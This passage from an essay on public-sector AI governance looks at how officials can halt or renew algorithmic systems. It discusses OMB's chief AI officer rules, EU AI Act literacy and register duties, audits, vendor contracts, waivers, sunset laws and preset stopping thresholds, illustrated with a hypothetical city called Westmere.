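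The objection did not stop the grant, but nobody could later claim that officials had failed to warn ministers. In Westmere, a director who wanted to keep a system against the data scientist's written advice would have to sign a similar direction. Her signature would show that she had received the warning, a kind of fact that was very hard to establish in the Australian and Dutch inquiries. It would also make ignoring a real fault riskier for her. If specialists objected to everything to protect themselves, directors would soon sign without reading, and the procedure would work badly.

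### Teaching leaders about AI

Other reforms leave authority where it is and try to make the people who hold it more competent. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. The European Union weakened this requirement in 2026, citing the burden on smaller companies. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

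Whom the duty covers matters more than its wording. It applies to staff and others who deal with "the operation and use of AI systems". That clearly covers Westmere's caseworkers, and it may cover the director because her department uses the score. It probably doesn't cover an alderman who has never opened the software, so the law does least for the people with the most formal authority.

Training also has limits, since people who know a little about AI sometimes trust it too much. A director might learn more from an hour studying her own system's error rates than from a general course. She could practise on old cases by deciding whether to halt the system, then seeing what later tests found.

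A leader can also acquire competence by working alongside someone who has it. Britain has promised to put a digital leader on the executive committee of every public organisation by December 2026. The digital leader would hear about a system before the contract was signed and could object in front of colleagues, but a seat on the committee would not give her a veto. She may also be responsible for delivering the system, which would make it awkward for her to recommend stopping it. The government has published no evaluation of whether departments that already had such a leader made better decisions about AI.

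### Chief AI officers in Washington

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office usually called M-25-21, requires each American federal agency to have a chief AI officer. It replaced a Biden-era memo. Eight months later, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) advised agencies to check even free open-source models against M-25-21.

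In large agencies, the chief AI officer must hold a senior executive post and advise the agency's head. An existing official can take the job only if she has significant expertise in AI. The officer is also vice-chair of a board that is led by the deputy secretary and includes lawyers, privacy specialists and budget officials. Like Fulton's proposals, the board is meant to bring specialists and administrators together.

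OMB makes agencies and these officers responsible for ending AI uses that lack the required safeguards, but agencies decide who gives the order, and some have named that person. National Law Review reports that the chief AI officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs can suspend or terminate such uses, as can the chief information officer at the federal consumer-finance regulator. These are among the clearest cases of an organisation giving a technical leader the authority to halt AI.

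The same officers must also promote AI. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". Officers whose success depends on adoption may be slow to stop a system.

Workload is a more ordinary problem, because an agency could comply with the memo by giving the title of chief AI officer to an official who is already too busy. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) found that some chief AI officers were acting appointees or combined the job with unrelated duties and had little support. The Department of Homeland Security had an established review process, while a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still writing its procedures.

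### Audits, registers and contracts

Outsiders can supply knowledge that neither the leaders nor their staff have. The audits in Rotterdam and the outside examination in Nissewaard preceded a halt in the use of the systems, but city officials had asked for much of that work. Compulsory audits may achieve less than requested ones. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for "Null Compliance" (2024), they found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it.

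An audit may also be lenient if the vendor pays for it, because the vendor can then choose the auditor, the data and the question. A city would learn more if it set the question itself, for instance whether the score does better than random selection among people with several employers, and if the auditor reported to the council as well as to the director.

Outsiders can use registers to find out which systems exist. Under Article 26(8) of the AI Act, public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. This rule is unusually easy to apply because an official needs no technical knowledge to check for an entry. It will take effect on the same dates as the rest of Article 26.

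Existing registers have been incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 20 agencies' lists of AI uses for 2022 and found that only five gave full information on every use. Two of the lists included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 entries in the government's register in January 2025. Rotterdam's entry misstated its model's use of age. A register would do more to close the gap if each entry listed the official who can halt the system and the date that official last saw its error rates.

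Contracts can require vendors to share knowledge they would otherwise keep to themselves. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes federal requirements from December 2025 that agencies ask vendors for documents on a model's training, the steps taken to reduce its risks, and its scores on tests of accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* adds that agencies must consult legal, IT, privacy and operational staff when they plan to buy AI. A purchasing team that included such staff might have asked San Diego's council how to turn off the cameras without turning off the lamps.

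A vendor's tests may not reflect a city's own residents, so besides documents, Westmere would need the right to have an outsider run the software on old claims, to receive error rates for different groups, and to end the contract without penalty if the results fall below an agreed level. OMB does not require federal agencies to obtain a vendor's source code. An agency without the code can enter test cases and study the answers, as reporters did when they exposed New York's chatbot.

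Vendors may raise their prices or refuse such terms. Washington can insist on them, but a town of 30,000 people usually can't. Small cities might do better by adopting identical clauses, because a vendor that refused them would lose dozens of customers. Amsterdam drafted standard terms for buying algorithms, and the EU has since published voluntary model clauses based on them. A city should also track when its existing contracts expire and begin negotiating well before the first one does.

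### Making continuation a decision

A system normally keeps running if a director does nothing, but some rules reverse this default. OMB gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before launch and an impact assessment. An agency that had not applied them by 3 April 2026 had to safely stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

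For *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Some, including NASA and the Department of Labor, had met the requirements, others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Several agencies had reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy, for example, had reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory.

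The agency that wants to keep a system also decides whether the strict rules apply to it. Reclassifying a system may be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails, for example, is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. In the 2025 federal inventory, agencies listed 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that they judged not to be high-impact despite belonging to categories presumed to be, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised that some AI for evaluating job applicants probably also falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

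An agency can also keep using a system if its chief AI officer waives a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and cannot delegate the decision. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies must now disclose waivers publicly. The waiver process at least requires an identifiable official to take responsibility for the decision to continue, which nobody had to do in Seattle.

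Pilots are a gentler way to make officials decide whether to keep a system. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them. It sets no maximum length, so an agency could extend a pilot repeatedly and avoid the safeguards for years. Amsterdam's pilot worked better because the city had agreed beforehand what the model had to achieve. A pilot needs an end date, a measure of success, and an official who must sign for it to continue.

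Expiry dates have a longer history in American state government, where 36 states passed "sunset" laws from 1976 onward. These laws abolished agencies on a set date unless legislators renewed them. In a 1990 review, Richard Kearney found that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of time, and legislators renewed most of the agencies anyway. A city that made all 86 of its AI tools expire every year would probably rush the reviews and renew every tool. It would do better to reserve expiry dates for the few systems that affect benefits, policing or emergency care.

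### Setting the threshold beforehand

Medical researchers often agree on stopping rules before a trial begins. An independent committee sees the results as they arrive and recommends stopping if they pass a preset limit. In 2002, a large American trial of combined hormone therapy ended about three years early because breast cancer cases had passed such a limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The committee could interpret the statistics, and those with formal authority had already accepted what would count as too much harm.

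Westmere could adopt a similar rule, but would need to design it carefully to avoid suspending a sound system by chance. Before the software arrived, 100 checks found an average of 12 errors. Suppose the city suspends the score after any month in which 100 checks find 12 or fewer. Even if the average is still 20, chance alone will produce such a month about 2.5 per cent of the time. Over a year, the city would have roughly a one in four chance of suspending a sound system.

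Requiring two such months in a row would reduce that chance to under 1 per cent. But if the software had become no better than the old method, the city would take nearly five months on average to suspend it, compared with less than two under the simpler rule. The data scientist can calculate these figures, but it is the alderman's job to choose between risking a needless suspension and risking three more months of poor scores. She can choose calmly because nothing has gone wrong yet.

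The director might be tempted to protect the figure, perhaps by counting trivial mistakes as errors, so someone outside her department should count the errors.

This threshold would not have caught the fault that Westmere's caseworker noticed, because the total number of errors found that month looked good. A second threshold, for differences between groups, would help only if somebody had thought of the affected group in advance. Westmere would still need a caseworker who reports what she sees, and a small random sample of claims each month that the data scientist can order without asking the director.
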